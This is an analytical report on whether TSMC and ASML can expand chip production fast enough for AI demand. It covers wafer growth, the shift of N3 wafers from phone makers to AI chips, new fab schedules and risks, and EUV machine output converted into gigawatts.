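Past growth may understate how fast TSMC can expand, because for much of the period customers didn't want more wafers. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2023 reports shipments of 12.0 million wafers, against a capacity of 16 to 17 million. With more than a quarter of its capacity idle, TSMC had little reason to expand faster. N5 lost a lead customer in its first year, when trade restrictions made TSMC stop producing for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. Frumusanu notes that this left Apple with nearly exclusive use of the node in 2020. N3B's cost and yield problems also held back demand for N3. None of these ramps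 shows how fast TSMC could have expanded if demand had exceeded supply from the start.

There is also reason to expect slower growth, because some of the increase since 2023 came from machines that TSMC already owned. heise online's *Expensive wafers bring TSMC a record year* reports that quarterly shipments rose about 13 percent during 2024, from just over 3.0 million wafers to more than 3.4 million, while TSMC's capacity grew by only 6 percent. Chiam and colleagues find that demand already uses all of N3's capacity, so TSMC can't increase output the same way on that node.

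Newer nodes also need more processing steps per wafer, so each wafer takes more machine time and floor space. By May 2024 TSMC had ten times as many EUV machines as in 2019, but by these estimates its annual output of N7 and newer wafers had grown only 4.4-fold. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because early N7 used little or no EUV. Still, a given number of new machines will probably add fewer N2 wafers than N5 wafers.

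Suppose the number of wafers for AI grows as fast as advanced output, and a gigawatt of AI chips still needs as many wafers as it does now. At 25 percent growth a year, output would reach 1.6 times its 2026 level in 2028 and 2.4 times in 2030, slightly less than the 1.8 and 2.6 times that low demand would require. At 50 percent, it would reach 2.3 times in 2028, which is too little for middle demand, and 5.1 times in 2030, which is just enough.

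TSMC has sustained output growth of 50 percent a year for three years at a time, starting from a million wafers a year or less. It now makes about 2 million a year on N3 alone. Four more years of 50 percent growth would bring N3 output to 10 million wafers a year, two-thirds of what TSMC shipped across all its nodes in 2025. Based on this record alone, growth closer to 25 percent a year looks more likely.

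## Moving wafers from phones to AI chips

Even if TSMC's advanced output grows by only 25 percent a year, the number of wafers for AI can grow much faster as long as AI companies can take wafers from other customers. Much of the recent growth in AI wafers came from this shift. Phones, PCs and other products used nearly 90 percent of TSMC's N3 and N5 wafers in 2025, so there were many wafers for AI companies to take over.

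### AI's share of each node

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that data center GPUs would get about 20 percent of the leading-edge wafers made by 2030. Epoch AI thought AI might dominate leading-edge production, since Apple had taken around 90 percent of N3 production in 2023 and Nvidia could probably outbid Apple. But it left this out of its main forecast. As an upper limit, it calculated that using all of TSMC's N5 and newer capacity for GPUs would raise the available computing power about tenfold.

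AI companies have taken over wafers faster than that forecast assumed:

| Year | AI share | Wafers in the denominator | AI chips counted | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 5% | N5 | Nvidia's H100 only | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 7% | N3 and N5 | accelerators from four designers | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 10% or 12% | N3 and N5 | accelerators from four designers | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | just under 60% | N3 | accelerators, CPUs and network chips | Chiam and colleagues |
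| 2027 | 86% | N3 | accelerators, CPUs and network chips | Chiam and colleagues |

These percentages can't be read as a single series because the totals they are based on differ too much. Epoch AI's two figures for 2025 differ mainly for this reason. The 12 percent is a share of output in the year to August 2025, while the later estimate of 10 percent is a share of the larger output in calendar 2025. Both work out to roughly 400,000 wafers for AI.

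The jump to nearly 60 percent is harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. Most accelerators were still made on N5 that year. Moving them to N3 raised AI's share of N3 and lowered its share of N5, but did not by itself give AI more wafers.

Counting N3 and N5 together gives a fairer comparison. TSMC is making about 2 million N3 wafers in 2026, including about 1.2 million for AI. The company's revenue shares for the second and third quarters imply about 2.6 million N5 wafers a year. If AI uses 350,000 of those, close to what it used in 2025, it would have about a third of the combined total, up from about a tenth in 2025. The number of AI wafers would have roughly quadrupled in a year, while TSMC's output on the two nodes grew by about a third. The increase for accelerators alone would be less than fourfold,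 because the 2026 figure also includes CPUs and network chips.

### How phone makers free up wafers

Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, a little over a fifth of the node's output. They calculated how many more accelerators TSMC could make if it moved some of those wafers to AI. The last column converts the moved wafers to gigawatts, using Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.

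| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Additional Rubins | Or additional TPU v7s | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 |

Moving all 437,000 wafers would add about 8 gigawatts, but nobody expects TSMC to stop making phone chips on N3 within a year. By Patel's ratio, 2 gigawatts of Rubins would also take 340,000 memory wafers.

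Expensive memory gives phone makers one reason to give up wafers, because higher phone prices reduce sales and therefore the need for processors. According to Chiam and colleagues, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek still had orders in place in March 2026 for low single-digit growth in phone sales, although there were already signs of a low double-digit decline. If sales fall 12 percent instead of growing 3 percent, phone makers will need about 15 percent fewer chips than they ordered. That would free about 64,000 N3 wafers, enough for 1.2 gigawatts of AI chips.

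TSMC's results fit this account. In July, TSMC warned that rising component prices were hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets. Its smartphone revenue had fallen 4 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, had risen 20 percent. High-performance computing made up 66 percent of revenue and smartphones 22 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, the shares were 57 and 30 percent, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of that quarter's call, though phone makers order more at that time of year.

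Still, falling phone sales will probably free up fewer N3 wafers than the size of the drop suggests. N3 chips go into expensive phones, where memory makes up a smaller part of the price. Higher memory costs should therefore hurt sales of cheap phones most, and those mostly use chips made on older nodes that can't produce the latest accelerators.

Phone makers also free N3 wafers when they move to N2, as Apple is already doing, even if their sales hold up. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of AI's expected 86 percent share in 2027 to moves that phone makers had already planned, and think the shortage is speeding up those moves. A phone maker that can't get enough N3 wafers can keep selling an older chip for longer or go straight to N2. Both choices take time to free wafers, because engineers design a chip for a particular node and need more than a year to design its successor.

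### How TSMC chooses among customers

TSMC has financial reasons to favor AI companies over phone makers. AI chips have larger dies and more complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI companies have also driven most of its recent growth, and their long-term contracts for computing help TSMC predict future orders. Patel adds that TSMC's profit margins are higher on AI chips because it leads other foundries by more there than in phone chips.

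TSMC's price increases do little to limit AI demand. In June, TechNode reported that N3 prices would probably rise about 15 percent in the second half of 2026. That would add about $165 million to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of Rubins. Such an increase would affect a phone maker much more than Nvidia.

Nvidia's early commitments seem to have mattered more. According to Patel, Nvidia offered orders it couldn't cancel. TSMC then checked with memory and circuit board suppliers that Nvidia would be able to use the wafers. During the same period, one of the chips Nvidia's competitors were planning was delayed by a couple of quarters.

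Over about six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its planned TPU production several times, largely to supply Anthropic, and had to explain the rush to TSMC. Then use of Google's own AI products surged, and Google asked for more when TSMC had almost no capacity left for 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data, so the order of events is more reliable than the motives he gives.

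According to SemiAnalysis's numbers, as quoted in the Patel interview, Nvidia will have more than 70 percent of N3 capacity by 2027. If AI's total share is 86 percent, Google, Amazon, AMD and every other AI designer would share less than 16 percent of the node.

TSMC also prefers steady business. Amazon designs both Trainium and a general-purpose CPU called Graviton, and Patel says TSMC is much more eager to supply wafers for Graviton. TSMC likewise favors AMD's CPUs over its GPUs. CPU sales grow slowly but predictably, which appeals to a company that has to pay for its fabs even when demand is weak. This preference limits the number of wafers available for accelerators. However, some of the CPUs are used for AI, and TSMC says AI agents are increasing the number of CPUs that AI data centers need.

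Individual customers can still get more capacity during a shortage. In September, Chen reported that Amazon had received more N3 capacity after finishing more AI chip designs, although Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations. Such a change only moves AI chips from one company to another, unless the wafers would otherwise have been used for phones or PCs.

### How much is left to take

If AI's share of a fixed number of wafers rises from 12 to 60 percent, AI gets five times as many wafers without a new fab. A rise from 60 to 86 percent gives it 1.4 times as many. After that, AI can get at most 16 percent more wafers, and only if the node makes no other chips.

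Most of this gain on N3 will be gone by the end of 2027. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that TSMC plans to reach 180,000 N3 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. That suggests about 2.5 million N3 wafers in 2027, a quarter more than in 2026.

| N3 wafers, millions | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.2 | 2.15 | +0.95 |
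| Everyone else | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The number of N3 wafers used for AI chips would grow 1.8-fold, with nearly half of the increase coming from other customers. This is close to the doubling of output that the middle demand case requires for 2027. But total AI chip output will grow less, because Nvidia will make fewer Blackwells on N5 as Rubin replaces them. In 2028, only 0.35 million N3 wafers will be left to take from other customers.

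Patel was more pessimistic in March, when he said that no more capacity could be moved away from phones and PCs. This is hard to reconcile with his firm's forecast of 86 percent, published the same month, unless he meant no more than the shift already planned.

N5 still has a lot of capacity, and most of its wafers go to customers outside AI. But AI chip designers are moving from N5 to N3, and TSMC is converting some N5 machines to N3 as well.

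### Whether N2 can repeat the gain

N2 now looks much as N3 did a few years ago, with a phone maker as the main customer. Patel says Apple has most of N2's output in 2026 and will have close to half in 2027, and that its share will then fall sharply. AMD is the early exception, since it is making AI chips on N2 at about the same time as Apple is making phone chips. Patel considers this a big risk for AMD because the process is so new.

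정 puts N2 capacity at 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027, or about 1.3 million wafers in 2027. If AI chips start with 20 percent of those wafers and their share later rises to 86 percent, as on N3, their N2 wafers would more than quadruple. But AI chips would already have 2.15 million N3 wafers, so their total on the two nodes would rise only from 2.4 to 3.3 million, or 1.4-fold. Even if AI chips used every wafer on both nodes, the increase would be 1.6-fold. The 20 percent is a guess, and a higher starting share would make both increases smaller.

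This second takeover will probably happen mostly in 2028 and 2029. Nvidia can't move Rubin to N2 without redesigning it, and TSMC is unlikely to push Apple out. Patel expects TSMC to give Apple slightly less than it asks for and to have AI companies prepay for new capacity. Apple has usually ordered about 10 percent more than it needed and cut back later, so the first reductions may mostly cover wafers Apple would have cancelled anyway.

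After that, AI companies may have no phone-dominated node to take over. Patel expects an AI company to be the first customer for A16, a variant of N2. For A14, due in 2028, TSMC reports strong interest from both phone and AI customers, and 张 quotes Wei as saying that A14 has more customers involved than N2 did at the same stage. TSMC expects A14 to be a larger node than N2, and N2 to be larger than N3. AI companies could therefore still get many more wafers, but TSMC would have to build the capacity for nearly all of them.

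## The fabs TSMC is building and when they will produce

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs in progress around the world, but it has given production dates for only four of them, all for N3. Two start in 2027 and two in 2028.

On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that the company would build 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six overseas, which makes 18 or 19. The transcript that TSMC published in July also has 13 for Taiwan. Reports of the October call differ on the total he gave. 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) gives nearly 20, which must be right given his breakdown, while 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives nearly 25. 张 gives both, with 25 in the summary and nearly 20 in the record of Wei's remarks.

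Some of the 13 are packaging plants, and TSMC hasn't said how many. The new plan also seems to count every phase of construction as a fab. TSMC's *Company Profile* lists six large 300 mm fabs in Taiwan today, but each is a complex built in several phases, so adding the 13 probably wouldn't triple TSMC's fabs there.

### The schedule

| Fab | Node | Start of volume production | Status in late 2026 |
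|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several phases | N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Ramping |
| Tainan, first new fab | N3 | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Installing machines |
| Tainan, second new fab | N3 | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 | On schedule |
| Sites not specified | A14 | 2028 | Trial production due in 2027 |
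| Arizona, fifth fab | Not specified | No date | Broke ground in December 2026 |

TSMC is building new N3 fabs even though, as Wei explained in October, it normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node has reached its target. The news service Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that TSMC would expand N3 in Taiwan, the United States and Japan. In July TSMC planned one new fab in each country, and in October it added the second one in Tainan. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu interprets that decision as a sign that TSMC is confident AI demand will stay strong for years.

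TSMC is also ramping N2 in several fabs at once, which *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes as part of an unprecedented expansion. N2 still brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue two quarters after its start, so A14 will probably add few wafers in 2028.

In July, TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, but it has given few dates for the program. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. He expected the extra money to pay for perhaps four or more fabs, counting packaging plants. TSMC broke ground on the fifth Arizona fab on December 4, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that it has no public production date. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026), the full plan has six to more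 than ten logic fabs, plus packaging plants and a research center. 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026) describes a 2,000-acre site that will make chips ranging from N4 to A14. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that President Trump told a crowd in Phoenix the investment had grown to $365 billion, but that TSMC confirmed it was still $265 billion.

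If the fifth fab takes three years, it will start production at the end of 2029 and add a little output in 2030. TSMC announced the second Arizona fab in December 2022, so that one will have taken nearly five years to reach production. At that pace, the fifth would start in the second half of 2031.

Wei said in October that TSMC had sent a team to evaluate production in Texas. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) adds that TSMC might work with Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is planning there. A Texas fab is unlikely to affect supply before 2030 unless TSMC can use a building that someone else has already started.

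### How many wafers the plan adds

The monthly capacities below come from the Taiwanese press reports that 정 cites, which describe a plan TSMC shared with its suppliers. The growth figures are calculated from those capacities.

| Wafers per month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | Growth in 2026 | Annual growth rate in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 | 1.4–1.5 times | 1.4 times |
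| N2 | Just starting | 90,000 | 110,000 | – | 1.5 times |
| Both | About 130,000 | 270,000 | 320,000 | About 2 times | 1.4 times |

Judging roughly from TSMC's revenue, 180,000 wafers a month at the end of the year looks a little low. N3's share of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 implies about 220,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, or about 190,000 if the 15 percent price increase that TechNode expected had taken full effect.

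The N2 figure of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of the year is harder to confirm. At an assumed price of $30,000 a wafer, N2's third-quarter revenue corresponds to only about 36,000 wafers a month. TSMC started those wafers about three months before it sold them, so capacity was already higher by the time of sale. Still, capacity must grow very quickly to reach 90,000 by the end of the year.

Wei expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027, which is consistent with monthly capacity rising only from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers. If N2 capacity rose steadily to 90,000 a month during 2026, it averaged around 50,000, or 600,000 wafers over the year, compared with 1.3 million in 2027. Most of the increase therefore comes from having a full year of the capacity that TSMC installed in 2026.

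TSMC has also given growth rates for longer periods. On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs quoted two from its technology symposium: about 70 percent a year for the N2 family from 2026 to 2028, and 25 percent a year for N3 and N5 together from 2022 to 2027. The second rate explains why Hou's 25 percent seemed too low for N3 alone. Wei answered that the numbers were now bigger, but didn't say by how much.

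Estimating N3 capacity in 2028 requires a guess about the size of the new fabs. In 2022 TSMC said its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Four new N3 fabs of that size would add 100,000 wafers a month to the 180,000 at the end of 2026, though probably not all of that capacity would come before 2029.

| Annual capacity, millions of wafers (estimate) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
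|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| N2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 or more |
| Total | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 or more |
| Multiple of 2026 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 or more |

These multiples, 1.5 in 2027 and 1.8 in 2028, happen to match what the low-demand scenario requires. The middle-demand scenario requires 2.0 in 2027 and 2.7 in 2028. AI companies can make up some of the difference by taking wafers from phone makers, mostly in 2027.

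The new fabs will add little supply in 2027. If the first Tainan fab starts production in April and reaches full capacity by December, and the Arizona fab starts in August, together they would add roughly 140,000 wafers that year, less than 6 percent of N3 capacity. Many of those wafers would not become finished accelerators until 2028.

The new fabs matter far more by 2030. A fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month can supply about 5.5 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. AI gets about 100,000 N3 wafers a month in 2026 and would need 458,000 a month in 2030 in the middle demand scenario. Making up the difference would take 14 such fabs. It would take five or six in the low demand scenario and 34 in the high one.

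TSMC's 18 or 19 fabs are therefore roughly enough for middle demand only if TSMC fills nearly all of them by early 2030 and AI companies get most of the wafers, which are optimistic assumptions. Some of the 18 or 19 are packaging plants, and others may be N2 fabs that the 2026 figures already include. Wafers taken from phone makers would offset part of this reduction in new capacity.

### Why a fab takes two to three years

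*TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) summarizes TSMC's position that there are no shortcuts to building a fab faster. Each stage depends on the one before it, although some can overlap.

To build a fab, a company first needs stable, vibration-free land, permits, and a commitment from the utilities to supply power and water. Getting these can take years, but the company can do it before deciding exactly what to build. TSMC bought a second large piece of land in Arizona before the July announcement, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

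Putting up the shell usually takes about a year. The floor under the machines must be unusually stiff, because tiny vibrations would blur the circuit patterns. Builders then fit out the cleanroom, where fans constantly circulate filtered air, and install pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. The fab also needs its own electrical substation and a plant to treat its waste.

Technicians then install the machines, of which a large fab has many hundreds, and connect each one to power, vacuum pumps, gas lines and drains. An EUV machine arrives in pieces and takes months to assemble and align. These machines are in tight supply, so the order in which they arrive can also determine how quickly a fab opens.

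Engineers then have to show that the fab makes the same chips as existing ones. They send test wafers through the whole process, which has more than a thousand steps and takes about three months. If the results are off, they adjust machines and try again, so two or three rounds can take more than half a year. Customers also test the chips before they accept a new fab.

TSMC's second Arizona fab will start production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months after the building was finished. Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that construction was complete, but in October TSMC was still moving in and installing machines.

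Volume production is only the start of a fab's ramp to full output. The new N3 fabs should reach full output faster than the first N3 fabs did, because TSMC has already solved most of the node's yield problems and can copy the process, which it won't be able to do for the A14 fabs.

Because of these delays, new spending takes years to increase output much. In January, Wei said that the 2026 budget would contribute almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, according to TSMC's transcript. He said the company was spending the money to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

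### Taiwan compared with Arizona

TSMC announced the second new Tainan fab in October 2026 and expects production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The second Arizona fab needs about that long just to go from a finished building to production. Arizona has been slow, but this comparison exaggerates the difference, because TSMC must already have had the land in Tainan and had probably started some of the work before the announcement.

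TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production began in late 2024. The second fab was originally due in 2026, so TSMC's statement that this fab is slightly ahead of schedule refers to a later, revised date.

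In Taiwan, construction crews can move from one TSMC fab to the next, and most suppliers already have staff nearby. Engineers at a new N3 fab in Tainan can get help from people who run the same process a short distance away. In Arizona, TSMC has had to train workers, persuade suppliers to move and get permits from several levels of government. Some of this gets easier with each fab. Since April, TSMC has moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year, which is weak evidence that it is learning.

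The extra cost lowers TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the chips. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, expects overseas fabs to reduce it by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs ramp up. If overseas fabs brought in 15 percent of revenue by then, which is a guess, a reduction of 3.5 points would mean that an overseas wafer costs about 75 percent more to make than a Taiwanese one. The difference would be smaller if the overseas share were higher, and larger if customers pay extra for American wafers.

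TSMC has a gross margin of 66 percent and can afford the cost of its Arizona fabs, so time and labor are more likely than cost to limit how much capacity they add by 2030.

### What TSMC can do sooner

If the supply-chain figures are right, TSMC's N3 capacity rose by about 55,000 wafers a month during 2026. None of the increase came from the four new fabs, because the first opens in 2027. TSMC must have added this capacity by installing more machines in existing buildings, converting N5 machines and increasing the output of the machines it had, but it hasn't said how much each method contributed. The increase equals the capacity of two new fabs and could supply 12 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

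Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports the conversion of N5 machines to N3 alongside the new construction. Conversion is fairly quick because N5 and N3 share many steps, but TSMC loses N5 wafers in exchange, and an N3 wafer takes more machine time. If it takes 25 percent more, converting a tenth of N5 capacity would remove about 22,000 N5 wafers a month and add about 17,000 N3 wafers, enough for 3.7 gigawatts a year.

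TSMC's N5 revenue fell by only about 1 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, so there is little sign yet of conversion on that scale. Higher prices or better productivity could have offset the revenue lost to a larger conversion, but TSMC could probably still convert much more, as long as it keeps enough N5 lines for Blackwell and customers outside AI.

TSMC can also share steps between nodes without fully converting a line. The upper wiring layers of a chip are relatively coarse, so machines on an N7 line can make some of them for an N5 wafer, which frees an N5 machine to work on N3. Wei described this as flexible support among N7, N5 and N3. Sharing only helps when the borrowed machine does a step that was limiting output. N7 lines can't relieve a shortage of EUV machines because they have few EUV machines themselves.

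TSMC can also run its fabs above their rated capacity. The rating allows for maintenance, breakdowns and some idle time, and engineers can reduce all three. An extra 5 percent on N3 would be 9,000 wafers a month, or about 2 gigawatts of chips a year. But a breakdown then loses more output, because the other machines have no spare time to make up for it. The gain is also hard to repeat, because a line that already runs almost without pause has little idle time left to remove.

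### What could delay the plan

TSMC's management seems to worry about electricity more than any other constraint. According to StatementDog's account of the January call, when analysts asked about power for AI data centers, Wei said his first concern was the supply in Taiwan. TSMC already uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and most of the new fabs will be there. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and imports nearly all of its fuel. In *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, techsoda describes the pressure new fabs put on the grid as immense.

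A power shortage would probably delay new fabs before it affected existing ones, because the government has strong reasons to keep existing fabs supplied. TSMC might finish a building and then have to wait for a grid connection. Unexpected blackouts could still harm existing fabs, since even a brief one can ruin wafers in the middle of a step.

Techsoda also reports that TSMC has warned that conflict in the Middle East could raise the prices of specialized chemicals and gases. Taiwan buys much of its natural gas from the region, so a long disruption could affect the fabs' power as well as their materials. Higher prices alone wouldn't slow TSMC much at its current margins, but shortages would.

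Earthquakes are frequent in Taiwan, and TSMC designs its fabs for them. A quake near Tainan in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), less than 0.2 percent of that year's revenue. That loss is a poor guide to the damage from a much stronger quake close to the Tainan site, where TSMC makes most of its N3 and N5 wafers and is adding two more N3 fabs. If wafers spend three months in production, about 540,000 N3 wafers will be in process at any time once capacity reaches 180,000 a month. Losing them all would mean about 10 gigawatts fewer AI chips, even if TSMC could restart the machines immediately.

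A war or a blockade would do far more damage than any of these. The fabs depend on imported fuel, materials and spare parts, so they could stop even if they were undamaged. The overseas fabs could make up for only part of the lost production. If all four new N3 fabs are the same size, Arizona and Japan will have capacity for 50,000 of about 280,000 N3 wafers a month when the fabs are full, or 18 percent. N2 production is ramping up only in Taiwan, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. If TSMC lost its fabs in Taiwan, replacing them would take longer than the usual two to three years, because the engineers who know how to start a new fab are mostly in Taiwan too.

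## Lithography machines and other equipment

Every fab in TSMC's plan needs EUV machines from ASML, which sold 48 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. In October 2026, ASML said that even the larger output it had planned for 2027 and 2028 would not meet customer demand.

### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine reflects light off a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it can print much finer lines. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

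Patel describes four main parts:

- The light source drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the source.
- About 18 mirrors collect the light and focus it. Each has a coating of many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in the coating or the curvature can spoil the image. The German optics company Zeiss makes them.
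- The mask stage, which ASML builds in Connecticut, moves the mask back and forth.
- The wafer stage, built in Europe, moves the wafer in the opposite direction. Both stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity.

The machine scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, steps to the next one, and repeats dozens of times to cover the wafer. A die can't be larger than this field, which is 858 square millimetres. Each new layer has to line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometres. Errors from the machine's parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

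### Why ASML can't quickly build more

ASML has enough floor space for the next few years. In StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that the increases for 2027 and 2028 fit into existing cleanrooms. Getting thousands of specialized suppliers to expand at the same time is harder. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers. Patel puts the number at more than 10,000, but he seems to include the suppliers' own suppliers.

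Zeiss is probably the most important of them. Each machine needs 18 mirrors, so ASML needs about 1,200 for its 2026 output and nearly 2,000 for the 110 machines it is considering for 2028. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and training more takes a long time. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes the optics as the part that limits ASML. To help pay for Zeiss's expansion, ASML had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, according to longform.social.

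ASML's DUV business illustrates the delay. In 2025 ASML expected weak demand for immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, and had Zeiss prepare for far fewer of them. Demand then recovered, but ASML could ship only a small number in the first half of 2026. It expects to make up most of the shortfall in the second half. This planning mistake delayed deliveries to customers by several months, even though ASML has made immersion machines for many years.

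Suppliers also have reason to expand cautiously. In October 2024, ASML's *Q3 2024 financial results* (2024) reported that some customers were postponing fabs and would need EUV machines later than planned. A supplier that had expanded aggressively that year would have had idle workshops in 2025. Patel thinks this caution builds up along the supply chain, as each company plans for somewhat less than its customer asks for, and sometimes for only half.

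### ASML's output and plans

The figures through 2025 are the EUV sales in ASML's accounts and include a few High-NA machines, a newer and more expensive type. The plans cover only standard machines, which ASML calls low-NA.

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |
| 2026 (planned) | about 65 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 |
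| 2028 (under study in July 2026) | about 110 |

Output hardly grew between 2021 and 2025, and ASML now wants to more than double it in three years. It has raised its plans quickly. In April, MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gave a figure of at least 60 low-NA machines for 2026, and *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) gave about 80 EUV deliveries for 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to 65, announced a 30 percent increase for 2027 and said it was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. In March, Patel had expected ASML to take until the end of the decade to reach slightly more than 100 a year.

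The wafer capacity added each year is growing faster than the number of machines shipped, because newer models are faster. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that 30 percent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments do. By then, ASML will have nearly stopped shipping its older D model. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* gives the rated speed of the newer generation as 220 wafers an hour, up from 160. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. Many are software, so a fab can install them without stopping production for long.

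By October, customers were still raising their forecasts and ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 30 percent capacity increase for 2028, according to Fouquet in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8. The campus may help in 2029 and 2030 but is unlikely to do so sooner.

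By July, customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. A chipmaker that discovers in December 2026 that it needs more machines will therefore probably have to wait until 2028, unless another customer gives up its place.

### From exposures to gigawatts

Patel's estimate that the world's EUV machines could support 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year comes from counting exposures, where one exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through a machine. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV. The 55,000 N3 wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips therefore require about 1.1 million EUV exposures.

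The N5 and memory wafers add about 900,000 EUV exposures, bringing the total to about 2 million. Patel doesn't break down the 900,000, but if an N5 wafer needs 15 exposures, each of the 170,000 memory wafers needs just under five. Memory would then take up around 40 percent of the EUV time needed for a gigawatt of AI chips.

Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

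- Exposures per machine per year: 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 = about 590,000
- Machines per gigawatt: 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 = 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5

The same 3.5 machines can supply another gigawatt every year. Patel starts with the 250 to 300 machines already in use worldwide and adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and so on up to 100 for 2030, which gives about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year.

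### What changes the 200

Patel points out that AI won't get all the EUV machines. Phones and PCs also need EUV for their processors and memory. If the world adds 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, making them will take 70 to 105 machines, or between a quarter and two-fifths of those in use. A reasonable guess for AI's share of the machines in 2030 is half. AI's share of N3 will be much higher than half, but phone makers will still use a lot of N2, and ordinary memory will still need many machines.

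The speed of 75 wafers an hour is far below the rated speeds of 160 for the older machines and 220 for the newer ones. Fabs don't reach the rated speeds because fine patterns need a higher dose of light, which takes longer. If the newer machines' actual speed is higher by the same proportion as their rated speed, they process about 103 wafers an hour. The average across 275 older machines and 370 newer ones would then be 91 wafers an hour.

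TSMC doesn't publish the number of EUV exposures on an N2 wafer, so the table uses a guess of 25 for all the N3 wafers that N2 replaces. Memory makers are also using EUV for more layers on their newest products, so the table raises their exposures per wafer from just under five to seven.

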